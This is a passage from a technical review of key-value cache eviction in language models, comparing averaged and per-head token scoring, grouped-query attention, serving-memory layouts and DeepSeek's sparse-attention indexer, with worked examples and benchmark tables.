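A method can also obtain answer-like queries from a rough draft. *Lookahead Q-Cache* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that including one or two generated tokens in the observation window sharply improves the choice of entries, even when the tokens come from a poor answer. Its method first makes a small cache with SnapKV and uses it to write up to eight draft tokens. It then ranks all the prompt's entries by how much attention the draft's queries give them, and evicts the lowest-ranked ones. With 128 entries per head, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's LongBench average from 34.7 to 38.3.

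Zou and Yuan (2026), in *EchoKV*, explain that the prompt's queries are imperfect substitutes for answer queries because they differ in both position and content. Position affects how strongly a query matches each key, but correcting it alone is not enough. When Zou and Yuan moved the last prompt query to later positions, the 128 tokens it selected matched those selected by the true third answer query 93% of the time in the lowest layer, but only 43% in the top layer.

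Drafts can also be unreliable, because the model writes them from a cache that may already lack the evidence. In 20 examples, agreement between draft queries and true ones fell from 92% at the first step to 77% at the eighth. Choosing the small cache again halfway through raised agreement at the eighth step to 80%.

Zou and Yuan object that waiting for real answer queries defeats the purpose of eviction, because the full cache stays in memory. The same objection applies to their own method, which holds the full cache until its final selection because it must rank all the entries again. Drafting saves computation by not running the model over the full cache for several steps, but it does not remove the memory peak.

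### How long an early signal stays valid

The shift affects some heads more than others. In *CateKV*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish consistent heads, which focus on the same few tokens at the end of the prompt and throughout the answer, from adaptive heads, whose attention keeps moving. They classify heads by checking whether the last prompt queries focus on the same small set of tokens. When they classified 30% of heads as adaptive, the classification from each of 200 text samples matched the overall one for more than 80% of heads. A prefill score may serve consistent heads well, so CateKV keeps few cache entries for them and most entries for adaptive heads.

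*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* reports that masking retrieval heads during both prefill and decode does far more damage than masking them during decode alone. Heads therefore already do part of the retrieval during prefill, by moving information between tokens as the model reads. Eviction after prefill can't undo that transfer.

Go and Park found that head activity was stable across content tokens, but they did not test written reasoning that runs for thousands of tokens. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *ReasonAlloc* that the usefulness of individual heads fluctuates considerably from step to step during such reasoning. Their method therefore redivides each layer's budget among its heads at regular intervals. It guarantees every head at least about a quarter of an equal share, because a head that briefly lost its budget would also lose the entries needed to identify relevant tokens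 later. A head whose budget grows again can keep more of the tokens that follow, but it does not recover the entries it lost.

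## What averaging over heads does to token scores

Some eviction methods average attention over all the heads of a layer and keep the same tokens in every head. A token that only one head attends to strongly can then get a low score, and if the method evicts it, every head loses it. How likely this is depends mainly on how many heads attend to the token and how many tokens the method keeps.

### One reader among many heads

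Suppose a layer has *H* heads. One of them places attention mass *a* on an entry, and each of the others places a much smaller mass *e* on it. The entry's mean score is

$$\bar s=\frac{a+(H-1)e}{H}=e+\frac{a-e}{H}$$

Since *a* cannot exceed 1, the score can exceed *e* by at most 1/*H*. With 32 heads, that is about 0.03, even if the one head attends only to this token.

Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and a needle token scores 0.60 in one head and 0.001 in each of the other 31. Its mean score is (0.60 + 0.031)/32 = 0.0197. Ten other tokens on the topic of the question each score 0.03 in every head. If each head has room for ten tokens besides the sinks and the latest tokens, which most methods keep anyway, ranking by mean score keeps those ten and drops the needle.

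| Rule | Needle's score | Score of each on-topic token | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over heads | 0.0197 | 0.03 | The ten on-topic tokens, in every head |
| Maximum over heads | 0.60 | 0.03 | The needle and nine others, in every head |
| Separate ranking, head that reads the needle | 0.60 | 0.03 | The needle and nine others |
| Separate ranking, other 31 heads | 0.001 | 0.03 | The ten on-topic tokens |

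All three rules use the same memory, 320 entries. Averaging over heads drops the needle from the cache of the head that attends to it, and keeps ten tokens that each get a twentieth as much of that head's attention. Stronger attention from that head would not help, because the on-topic tokens take 0.30 of its attention. The needle can therefore get at most 0.70, which would give it a mean of only 0.023. If two heads each gave the needle 0.60, its mean would be 0.038 and it would rank first. Averaging over a small group also does less harm, since the same needle would average 0.151 in a GQA group of four.

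Scoring each token by its maximum over heads solves this problem, but all the heads still share one list of kept tokens. If each of the 32 heads put 0.60 of its attention on a different token, a shared list of ten would leave out 22 of those tokens under any scoring rule. Giving each head its own list of ten would keep all 32 and use the same amount of memory.

### What the head loses

Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, derive how much a head's output changes when it loses one entry. Let *o* be the output, *v* the entry's value and *a* its mass. Eviction takes *av* out of the weighted sum, and the softmax divides the remaining weights by 1 − *a* so that they again sum to one:

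$$o'=\frac{o-av}{1-a},\qquad\text{so}\qquad o'-o=\frac{a}{1-a}\,(o-v)$$

This is Go and Park's formula written in terms of the output before eviction, which lets a method compute it for every entry without trying each removal. For the needle, *a* = 0.60 and the factor *a*/(1 − *a*) is 1.5. If the needle's value is the single number 10 and the other values the head reads average 0, the output is 6 before eviction and 0 afterwards. The formula gives the same change, 1.5 × (6 − 10) = −6.

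Judged by total attention mass, the mean made the right choice in the example. Evicting the needle loses 0.631 summed over the 32 heads, while evicting an on-topic token loses 0.96. But the layer adds the heads' output vectors, and small changes in many heads partly cancel. Suppose every evicted value is the same distance from the average of the values its head still holds. Evicting an on-topic token then moves each head's output by 0.03 of that distance. The 32 changes add up to 0.96 only if they all point the same way. If they are perpendicular to one another, their sum has length 0.03 × √32 = 0.17, compared with 0.60 for the needle.

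Measurements suggest that the perpendicular case is closer to the truth. Maiorca and colleagues measured an input token's combined effect through the heads and compared it with the effect the token would have if the heads' contributions were perpendicular. In four trained models, the measured effect was at most 17% smaller. Losing a given amount of attention mass therefore probably does more damage when the loss falls on one head than when it is spread over many.

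The formula is exact for one entry, one head and the query that supplied the masses. For a set of evicted entries, *MomentKV* (2026; not the Moment-KV discussed below) gives the error as the lost mass times the difference between the average values of the evicted and kept entries. With H2O eviction in Llama-3-8B, the relative error was over 20% on average, and most of it came from the difference in direction between the two average values rather than the amount of lost mass.

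Attention mass alone is thus an incomplete score even within one head. When Goel and colleagues included the value vectors in the scores of three eviction methods, all three improved overall on LongBench, and H2O improved by more than 30%. H2O's baseline was low, however, because they processed prompts in blocks of 128 tokens and evicted entries as they went.

### Sinks and streaming heads in the sum

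Each head contributes a total attention mass of one to the sum. Suppose 24 of the 32 heads are streaming heads, and each puts 0.65 on the first token and 0.03 on each of the ten latest. These heads alone give the first token a mean of 0.49 and each recent token a mean of 0.0225. All eleven tokens therefore outrank the needle, which has a mean of 0.0197, whatever the other eight heads attend to.

Many methods exempt the sinks and a recent window from the ranking, so those tokens can't displace the needle. The exemption does not cover tokens just outside the window or other tokens that many heads routinely attend to. Go and Park leave the sink out when they score heads but include it when they rank tokens, and its large attention mass usually keeps it in the cache.

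*CompressKV* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem within a GQA group. If most of the group's heads are streaming heads, the group's combined score favours the first and last tokens, and the KV head loses the facts in the tokens between them.

### Two methods that average over all heads

*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) introduces TOVA, which evicts tokens once the cache is full. At each decoding step from then on, TOVA averages the newest query's attention weights for each token across all the heads in a layer, then deletes the token with the lowest average from every head in that layer. It does this separately for each layer.

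Oren and colleagues also tried TOVA and H2O with and without averaging over heads. They used Llama-2-7B, which has no grouped heads, and measured perplexity on whole books. With the full cache of 4,096 tokens, the perplexity is 7.16.

| Method | 64 tokens kept | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOVA, separate for each head | 11.13 | 8.69 | 7.52 |
| TOVA, averaged over heads | 9.53 | 7.71 | 7.25 |
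| H2O, separate for each head | 10.22 | 8.21 | 7.49 |
| H2O, averaged over heads | 10.20 | 8.22 | 7.50 |

Averaging clearly helps TOVA. Oren and colleagues attribute this to tokens being chosen more robustly, since a token's importance depends on all the heads. TOVA scores a token by its attention from a single query, so a single head can permanently lose a token after one momentary dip in attention. Averaging over 32 heads smooths out such dips. The H2O rows fit this explanation, because H2O already adds up attention over many queries, which leaves less noise for averaging to remove.

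Perplexity is a weak test of whether a cache has lost an important detail, though, because few words in a book depend on one distant fact. Oren and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on a retrieval task, but they found that TOVA, the averaged version, needs more memory when details matter. It came within 0.4 points of the full cache's perplexity with an eighth of the cache, but needed half the cache to come within one F1 point on questions about research papers.

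The tokens that survive are largely those one would expect an average to keep. TOVA has no protected window, yet 73% to 76% of the tokens it kept were recent, and it kept the first token to the end. When the cache had room for 256 tokens, possessive endings such as "'s" stayed for 1,134 steps on average, compared with 249 for all tokens.

Jana, Nishad and Singh (2026), in *Moment-KV*, average over heads in a setting where a mistake costs less. Their method keeps the prompt's whole cache and evicts only tokens that the model has generated. At each decoding step, it averages the attention on each generated token over all *H* heads and then updates a running score:

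$$I_j(t)=\alpha_m\,I_j(t-1)+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(h)}_{t,j}$$

αₘ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. When the number of generated tokens exceeds the budget, the method evicts the tokens with the lowest scores.

The running score adds a second kind of dilution. With a decay factor of 0.98, which Jana and colleagues used for some of their mathematics tests, a token that gets a mean of 0.001 at every step builds up to a score of 0.001/0.02 = 0.05. A token that one head in 32 reads once with attention mass 0.60 gains 0.019, which then fades. The cache could therefore drop an intermediate result that a single head needs much later.

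Jana and colleagues' main test has the model answer a batch of questions in one long output. With room in the cache for 512 generated tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.89 on outputs of 4,000 tokens and 49.63 on outputs of 8,000 tokens, compared with 59.63 and 53.41 for the full cache. They did not test a version with separate scores for each head, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from averaging. Compressing the prompt lowered accuracy much more. On the mathematics questions with 4,000-token outputs, accuracy fell from 50.38 to 25.19 when SnapKV also cut the prompt's cache to 2,048 tokens.

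### Averaging over a few chosen heads

If most heads only dilute the score, a method can leave them out. CompressKV chooses heads by how much attention they give to the whole answer span *A* of a needle test, at the steps where the model writes a token *y* from that span:

$$\text{score}(h)=\sum_{t}\mathbf 1[y_t\in A]\ \sum_{j\in A}\alpha^{(h)}_{t,j}$$

Lin, Wang and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads "semantic retrieval heads". Unlike the copy score, this score increases even when a head attends to "sandwich" less than to the sink, or attends to "eat" while the model writes "sandwich".

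The four best heads of each layer then choose the tokens:

1. Each of the four heads scores the earlier tokens much as in SnapKV, with the last eight prompt tokens as the observation window.
2. The method averages the four results and selects the highest-scoring tokens.
3. Every head in the layer keeps these tokens and evicts the rest.

Lin, Wang and colleagues varied the number of heads averaged over on Mistral-7B, which has 32 query heads per layer, with the compressed cache holding a mean of 256 tokens per layer. With the full cache, the model scores 47.82 on LongBench. The last column applies each average to the needle from the first example, assuming that the one head that attends to it is among those chosen.

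| Heads that choose the tokens | LongBench average | Needle's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV, no shared list | 43.76 | – |
| 2 | 44.33 | 0.301 |
| 4 | 44.96 | 0.151 |
| 6 | 44.79 | 0.101 |
| 12 | 44.96 | 0.051 |
| 24 | 44.30 | 0.026 |

The on-topic tokens still score 0.03, so the needle would lose its place in the cache only with 24 heads. LongBench scores also drop with 24 heads, but this may be a coincidence, because the best and worst head counts differ by just 0.66 points, two heads do about as badly as 24, and there is no estimate of the noise. Using four heads recovers 1.20 of the 4.06 points that SnapKV loses. Giving larger budgets to the layers that compression harms most adds another 0.47 points.

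Averaging over 24 heads, which is three quarters of the layer and presumably includes streaming heads, still scores 0.54 points above SnapKV. Excluding unhelpful heads therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Sharing one list of kept tokens across all heads may itself help, even though a head will lose any token it needs that the chosen heads ignore.

### What an average over heads measures well

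An average over heads can only work as a token score if it contains information about the text. The best evidence that it does comes from Maiorca and colleagues, who found agreement among 67 models on a document's profile, which is the attention each token receives from all heads together, weighted by vector size. A model's profile has a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, but only 0.02 when the consensus comes from a different document. The researchers removed the effect of position first, so the attention sink at the start of every text does not inflate the agreement. Punctuation does not explain the agreement either, because excluding punctuation from the comparison raised it slightly.

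The profile also correlates with how much each token influences the model's predictions. Maiorca and colleagues measured influence by how much a small change to a token's input vector changes the outputs from that position onwards. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, influence and the profile correlated at 0.635 over 85 documents. The correlation was 0.534 when attention was not weighted by vector size, as in methods such as TOVA. In Mamba and RWKV-4, which are recurrent and have no attention heads, each token's influence agrees with the attention profile about as well as it does in a transformer.

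Their explanation is a proof that each token must have a similar share of influence in two models if the models give nearly the same next-token predictions, including under small changes to the input, and their outputs vary smoothly enough. The step from influence to attention relies on the measured correlations.

Averages over heads are therefore good at picking out tokens that matter to a text as a whole. This may not hold for a password in a long report, which affects almost no predictions until someone asks for it. The study also used texts of at most 2,048 tokens. For eviction, Maiorca and colleagues scored each entry by the largest attention from any single query instead of the average, because an entry has to stay if even one later query needs it. They also used a small model's profile to correct the scores in five larger models, which helped in 13 of 15 settings, but the correction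 was different for each head.

### One list against many

Shared lists should do badly on needle tests, going by the arithmetic in the first example. *Who Should Score the Cache?* (Seregina, 2026) tests this directly on eight RULER tasks of about 4,000 tokens, with the question visible. In the "own" columns, each layer scores its own cache, while in the "chosen" columns, one layer from the middle of the model scores every layer's cache.

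| Model and cache kept | Full cache | Own, separate lists (SnapKV) | Own, one list | Chosen, separate lists | Chosen, one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10% | 90.8 | 39.2 | 49.5 | 75.1 | 82.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, 15% | 76.4 | 28.4 | 48.5 | 47.0 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10% | 93.0 | 57.4 | 77.1 | 87.2 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 5% | 91.7 | 57.6 | 56.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5% | 93.9 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 81.4 | 81.0 |

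When each layer scores its own cache, using one token list for all heads scores 10 to 20 points higher than using a separate list for each head in the first three models, and makes no clear difference in the other two. This is strong evidence that merging heads does not always lower accuracy. The most likely reason is that several heads attend to the needle but each ranks the needle's tokens imperfectly, so the average is more reliable than any one head's ranking.

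Results from *Random Attention* support the idea that recall draws on several heads. When only one of Qwen3-4B's eight KV heads kept a fact, the model produced the right value in 3% of trials with the best head and 1% with the next best. Copies in different heads together achieved more than the sum of what each achieved alone. If a model needs several heads to recall a fact, few entries should depend on a single head. A list of kept tokens shared by all heads preserves all the copies of a fact together, but wrongly dropping a token removes them all.

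Dilution appears in Seregina's results when the average includes poor scorers. Combining the rankings of all layers scored 36.9 points below the chosen layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 20.8 points below it in SmolLM2. Pooling only the 16 heads with the most attention on the answer beat the standard scoring by 26.0 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 9.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.7 in Mistral-Small-24B. The choice of heads to average seems to matter more than whether scores are averaged at all.

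Direct comparisons of the heads' preferred tokens have found both agreement and differences. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, found that the top 4,000 tokens of the 32 heads in a layer of Qwen3-8B overlap substantially during long mathematical reasoning. Their method merges each head's top tokens into one list and matches full attention on competition problems while skipping up to 87.5% of the tokens. However, it keeps the full cache, so a token skipped at one step can still be used later. *ProxyAttn* (2025) reports that when tokens are ranked by average score, all heads attend strongly to the top-ranked tokens and differ mainly in how far down the ranking their attention extends.

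*QASparse* (2026) also finds overlap among the highest-ranked tokens, but the overlap weakens as the lists get longer. *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) shows clearly different rankings among the heads of one layer and concludes that a shared list inevitably discards tokens that some heads need. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) points out that separate lists for each head can also miss important tokens, because a token outside the top ranks in every head can still contribute a good deal to the layer's output through many heads together.

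### When averaging is safe

The length of the list sets a limit on how much harm averaging can do. For any one query, the mean scores of all tokens sum to one, because each head's masses do. If a list of *k* tokens leaves an entry out, at least *k* others score as high or higher, so the entry's own score is at most 1/(*k* + 1). Its score is also at least *a*/*H*. The entry is therefore certain to stay if

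$$a>\frac{H}{k+1}$$

If each head keeps a separate list of the same length, an entry is certain to survive when *a* > 1/(*k* + 1). In the worst case, averaging over 32 heads is about as bad as making each head's list 32 times shorter. With averaging, the needle with mass 0.60 is certain to survive once the list has 53 places, but the example had only ten. With 1,024 places, averaging cannot evict an entry that receives a mass above 0.031 from at least one head. This may partly explain why methods that keep hundreds of tokens per head seldom show the damage expected from the example.

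Averaging over queries as well as heads weakens the guarantee. If the score averages over a window of 32 queries, and one head attends to the needle at only one of them, the cache needs 1,706 places to guarantee that it keeps the needle. Like the guarantee for separate lists, this guarantee applies only to the queries used to compute the scores.

Averaging is safer when several heads in a layer attend to the same token, but that isn't always the case. Bayram's 47 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B come to about 1.5 per layer, so many layers must have one or none. Averaging over all heads is reasonable when the list of kept tokens has many times more places than the layer has heads, when the scoring queries already attend to what the answer needs, and when the task depends on the text as a whole. It is also reasonable when the method can read a skipped token again later. It is riskiest when a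 short list has to preserve an isolated fact in the prompt. In that case, averaging over a few heads that have proved good at retrieval is safer, and a separate list for each head protects a token that only one head attends to.

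## Why several heads often share one list of tokens

A method can't always give every head its own list. The query heads of a GQA group share their stored keys and values, and serving software runs most easily when all the caches in a layer have the same length. Some recent models are trained to select one set of tokens for all the heads in a layer.

### Merging scores within a GQA group

Evicting a cache entry removes it for every query head in the group, so a method must merge the heads' scores. Taking the maximum can rank tokens differently from taking the sum or the mean.

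Suppose four query heads share a KV head that has room for one more entry. Token A receives 0.40 of one head's attention and 0.01 from each of the other three. Token B receives 0.15 from every head. The last two rows estimate the damage from evicting each token, assuming that both tokens' values are equally far from the average of the values each head still holds.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
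| Mean score | 0.108 | 0.15 |
| Maximum score | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Damage if the heads' output changes point the same way | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Damage if the changes are perpendicular | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The mean keeps B and the maximum keeps A. B is the right choice if the changes add up, and A is if they are perpendicular. Measurements by Maiorca and colleagues suggest that the changes are closer to perpendicular, but those measurements covered all the heads of a layer, not just the few that share a KV head.

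Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *KVpop*, argue for the maximum on similar grounds. They train a small network for each KV head to predict how much attention a token will receive after it leaves a protected window of the *w* most recent tokens. With *g* for a query head in the group and *N* for the number of later queries in the training text, the target for token *t* is

$$r_t=\max_g\ \log\Big(\epsilon+\frac1{N}\sum_{i\ge t+w}\alpha^{(g)}_{i,t}\Big)$$

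where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The maximum expresses the rule that an entry should stay if any of the query heads relies on it. Hauzenberger and colleagues note that the mean may be preferable when broad usefulness matters more than rare needs of single heads, but that it can undervalue a token crucial to one head.

The target still averages over later queries. If a head puts attention mass 0.60 on a token for one query and none for the other 5,999, the average is 0.0001. A token that gets 0.001 from every query has an average ten times as high. Taking the maximum over heads therefore does not help an entry that a head uses only briefly.

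The method works well on long mathematical reasoning. With KVpop keeping 2,048 entries per KV head, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 44% of the problems in four competition sets, compared with 45% with the full cache. A model trained in the same way to use only sinks and recent tokens solved 33%. These scores reflect the whole method, including the retraining of the model, so they don't isolate the effect of the maximum.

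### How much the choice of maximum or mean matters

*ReSQue* (Choi, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested the two rules directly on models that process video. The model has to compress its cache as the frames arrive, before anyone asks a question. For each query head, the researchers fitted eight artificial query vectors whose average attention approximates that of real questions about 570 other videos. These vectors score the cached tokens, and each KV head keeps the tokens whose maximum score over its query heads is highest. The table compares this rule with taking the mean, using the same vectors. Each figure is the average accuracy on three sets of questions about long videos, and the column headings give the approximate number of video tokens per KV head.

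| Model | Maximum, 6,000 | Mean, 6,000 | Maximum, 3,000 | Mean, 3,000 | Maximum, 1,000 | Mean, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.1 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 56.7 | 54.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 60.5 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 54.7 | 54.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 51.3 | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 48.2 |

Over the 27 combinations of model, question set and cache size, the mean scored lower than the maximum in 21, the same in three and higher in three. The maximum's advantage is consistent but small, at most 1.1 points in the averages. It also fits slightly awkwardly with the theory behind the method. Choi and colleagues aimed to preserve as much of the questions' attention as possible, and when that attention is summed over a group's heads, the goal calls for the sum or the mean. They describe the maximum as an empirical choice. The example of tokens A and B suggests that the maximum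 can still score higher because preserving the most attention mass does not always preserve the most output.

Another of their experiments helps explain why the difference is small. Instead of fitting one artificial vector per query head, they fitted a single vector for all the query heads in a group. Accuracy on one of the question sets fell by only 1.1, 0.6 and 0.1 points in the three models. Query heads that share keys apparently attend to much the same tokens, at least in video, so the method of merging their scores makes little difference.

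Sharing one vector across a whole layer lowered the scores of the two Qwen models by 7.1 and 8.7 points. Each KV head has its own keys, so a query vector that finds the right tokens in one head may find the wrong ones in another. This can happen even when both heads need exactly the same tokens, so the drop in scores does not show that different KV heads need different tokens.

The mean sometimes works better than the maximum. Akulov, Sana and colleagues (2025), in *KVCompose*, compared the rules on a tenth of the RULER examples with Llama-3.1-8B. The maximum was slightly better when the question was in view, but the mean was best when it wasn't. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, found the maximum better without the question. The two teams used different tasks and sources of scores, and Akulov and colleagues were also choosing how to merge scores for setting layer budgets. Either rule seems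 defensible for an ordinary GQA group.

### Why serving software prefers equal lengths

When software stores a layer's cache as one rectangular block, the KV head with the most entries sets the length of every row. Suppose one of eight KV heads keeps 4,000 entries and the other seven keep 500 each. They hold 7,500 entries in total, but a rectangular block needs 8 × 4,000 = 32,000 places, so 77% of it is empty. Storing the heads separately, as Rehg does, saves that memory but requires attention code that can handle rows of different lengths.

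Many serving systems, including vLLM, divide the cache into blocks that each hold a short run of tokens, and the attention code uses a table to find each block. Eviction frees a block only if it removes every token in it. If blocks hold 16 tokens and a method keeps a random quarter of all tokens, the chance that a given block is empty is 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%. Almost no memory becomes free until the system copies the remaining entries into fewer blocks.

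Keeping whole stretches of text avoids this problem. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) split a long text into segments of about 2,000 tokens and have the model write down which segment to read next. The software then edits the block table so that the existing attention code reads only the chosen segments. The same choice applies in every layer that normally attends to the whole text. Across 15 long-context tasks, this cut the number of tokens that Gemma-4-31B attended to by 45.8%, and average accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.1%. The method deletes nothing, so the model can return to a segment it has skipped.

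Unequal caches can also slow the model down. Hauzenberger and colleagues compared their method, which gives every KV head the same number of entries, with Dynamic Memory Sparsification (DMS), whose trained gates concentrate the cache in a few heads. When Qwen3-8B wrote 131,000 tokens, both methods needed about 19 GB of memory at their peak, compared with 36 GB for the full cache, but their equal-length method was faster than DMS. The test served one request at a time with ordinary research software, and the researchers leave open whether the advantage would persist with paged memory.

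A further problem arises when tensor parallelism splits a model across several graphics processors. Each processor handles some of the heads in every layer, and the layer isn't finished until the slowest processor is done. If four processors each handle two of the eight KV heads in the example, one reads 4,500 entries while the other three read 1,000 each. An even division would give each processor 1,875.

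*FairKV* (2025) evens out the load by measuring, on sample data, what share of the cache each head typically receives, then searching for a better assignment of heads to processors. Rearrangement alone is not enough in the example, because one processor must still read all 4,000 entries of the largest head. The method can also copy such a head to several processors and divide the requests among the copies. The assignment is fixed in advance, so it should work best when the same heads receive large caches on most inputs.

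### Different tokens in a cache of regular shape

A rectangular block requires the same number of entries for every KV head, but it doesn't require the same tokens. The order of the stored entries doesn't matter either, because attention is a weighted sum and each key already contains its token's position. SnapKV makes use of this freedom by giving each head its own list of a fixed length. KVCompose adds a way to decide how long the lists in each layer should be:

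1. Each KV head scores every token in the text by the attention it receives, and adds the token's average score over all the KV heads in the layer.
2. Each head sorts its tokens from highest to lowest score.
3. The method lines up the sorted lists. The best token of every head forms one "composite token", the second-best tokens form another, and so on.
4. Each composite token gets the average score of its members. The method ranks the composite tokens of all layers together and keeps the best, so some layers keep more than others.

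Suppose a layer has two heads. One scores tokens A, B and C at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The composite tokens are A with C, B with A, and C with B, with average scores of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. If the layer keeps two of them, the first head holds A and B and the second holds C and A. Both caches have two entries, so the software can treat them as an ordinary cache of length two.

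Although every head has its own list, the average added in step 1 lets the heads influence one another. Suppose the earlier needle scores 0.60 in one of eight KV heads and 0.001 in the other seven. Its average is 0.076, so its score becomes 0.676 in the head that reads it and 0.077 in the others. The on-topic tokens, which score 0.03 everywhere, rise only to 0.06, so the needle ranks above them in every head. When Akulov and colleagues left the average out, the heads' choices varied more and accuracy fell, most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B with the question in view. Sharing some information between heads can evidently help even when memory doesn't require it.

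The researchers tested the method on RULER with texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The table shows the percentage of the cache each method could remove before accuracy fell 20% from its full-cache level. TOVA keeps one list for all heads, and DuoAttention gives some heads a full cache and others a short one.

| Model and setting | KVCompose | TOVA | DuoAttention | SnapKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, question unseen | 80.9 | 46.9 | 74.5 | 6.9 |
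| Qwen3-14B, question unseen | 81.8 | 57.7 | 27.8 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, question unseen | 75.7 | 49.0 | 65.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, question in view | 71.4 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, question in view | 86.0 | 50.9 | 27.6 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, question in view | 83.0 | 81.4 | 69.6 | 78.2 |

KVCompose does best in five of the six settings, and its largest leads over SnapKV come when the question is unseen. Letting each head choose its own tokens can't explain those leads, because SnapKV does that too. Better token scores and uneven layer budgets are more likely reasons. When the question is visible, Qwen2.5-7B does better with TOVA's single list than with either method that keeps separate lists.

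Akulov and colleagues also removed the requirement of equal lengths. Their main summary measure averages accuracy over all levels of compression. With the question unseen, the regular version of KVCompose scores an average of 81.5 across the three models, and the version with unequal lengths scores 88.4, apparently on the same measure. Requiring equal lengths may therefore lower the score by about seven points. However, the comparison only simulated eviction by suppressing attention to the dropped entries, which saved neither memory nor time.

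### One selection for all heads in DeepSeek-V3.2

The methods so far adapt to a model that someone else has trained. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a language model trained to share one selection among all the heads of a layer. Its mechanism, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), adds a small scoring network to each layer, called the lightning indexer. For the token at position *t*, the indexer gives every earlier token *s* the score

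$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\big(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\big)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's own few heads, which are separate from the layer's attention heads. Each indexer head has a query *q* and a weight *w* that depend on the current token, and all of them share one key *k* for each earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a mismatch in one indexer head doesn't cancel a match in another. If two indexer heads have weights of 1 and dot products of 4 and −3 with a token, the score is 4 rather than 1.

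The layer selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and all its attention heads attend only to those. In a text of 131,072 tokens, that is 1.6%. The heads share the selection partly because the model compresses each token's keys and values into a single vector in its cache, which DSA has all the query heads of the layer share. The whole layer works like one large GQA group. DeepSeek explains that several queries must share each cache entry for the attention code to run efficiently.

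DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the layer's ordinary attention. For each query, the company summed the attention masses over all the attention heads and rescaled the result so that it totalled one. Since each of the *H* heads distributes a mass of one, the target is simply the mean over heads:

$$p_{t,s}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(h)}_{t,s},\qquad L=\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_t\,\|\,\text{softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

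The loss *L* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the indexer's distribution matches the target and grows as the two become less alike. In a first stage of 2.1 billion tokens, the model kept full attention and only the indexer learned. In a second stage of 943.7 billion tokens, the heads attended only to the selected tokens. The rest of the model learned to predict text under this restriction, while the indexer kept learning from the heads' attention to those tokens.

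The target has the same weakness as any average over heads, but the list is long enough to limit the harm. In a layer with 128 heads, a list of 2,048 tokens will always include any token that receives more than 0.063 of at least one head's attention, if the indexer matches its target exactly. But training only weakly penalizes the indexer for getting such a token wrong. If one head places 0.60 of its attention on a token and the others ignore it, the token's target is 0.0047, and giving it a tenth of that value adds only about 0.011 to the loss.

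A shared list is also safer in DSA than in eviction. DSA keeps every entry, so a token not selected for one query can still be selected for the next. The attention heads can also adapt to the shared list over hundreds of billions of tokens of training, whereas an eviction method imposes a list on heads trained without one. However, DSA saves only computation and doesn't shrink the cache.

DeepSeek compared an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, with V3.1-Terminus, the earlier model it was trained from, and found no substantial loss on short or long texts. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, and users rated the two models about equally in blind comparisons. These results show that a model can work well with one selection per layer, but not how well separate selections would have worked. The extra training may also have made up for some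 of the loss.

### Sharing the selection between queries and layers

DSA reduces the computation needed for attention, but the indexer still compares every query with every earlier token. *ADIndex* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that at 128,000 tokens the indexer accounts for 54.2% of the processor time spent reading the prompt. The paper's method reduces this time by letting neighbouring queries share part of the search. It was tested on two models that use DSA, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

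Neighbouring queries often need the same tokens. Sixteen queries that select 2,048 tokens each could select up to 32,768 different tokens. In tests on 100 long texts, the most that any group of 16 selected ranged from 4,486 to 22,688, depending on the layer. Qi and colleagues therefore chose a group size of 4, 8 or 16 queries for each layer. A smaller indexer, with an eighth as many heads, searches the text once per group and collects a shared bank of roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The original indexer then picks 2,048 tokens for each query from this bank and the few tokens that have appeared since the search.

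The groups consist of queries at neighbouring positions, so ADIndex doesn't change how attention heads share a selection. But training the smaller indexer raises the same problem of merging scores. Qi and colleagues convert the original indexer's scores for each query *i* into a distribution π and take the maximum over the group:

$$m_s=\max_{i\in\text{group}}\ \pi_{i,s}$$

They keep as many of the highest values as the bank has places, rescale them to sum to one, and train the smaller indexer to match them. A token useful to only one of the 16 queries can still enter the bank. Taking the mean would be riskier here, because each query can select only tokens in the bank. But the method can't correct the original indexer's omissions, since it learns from that indexer's scores and not from the attention heads.

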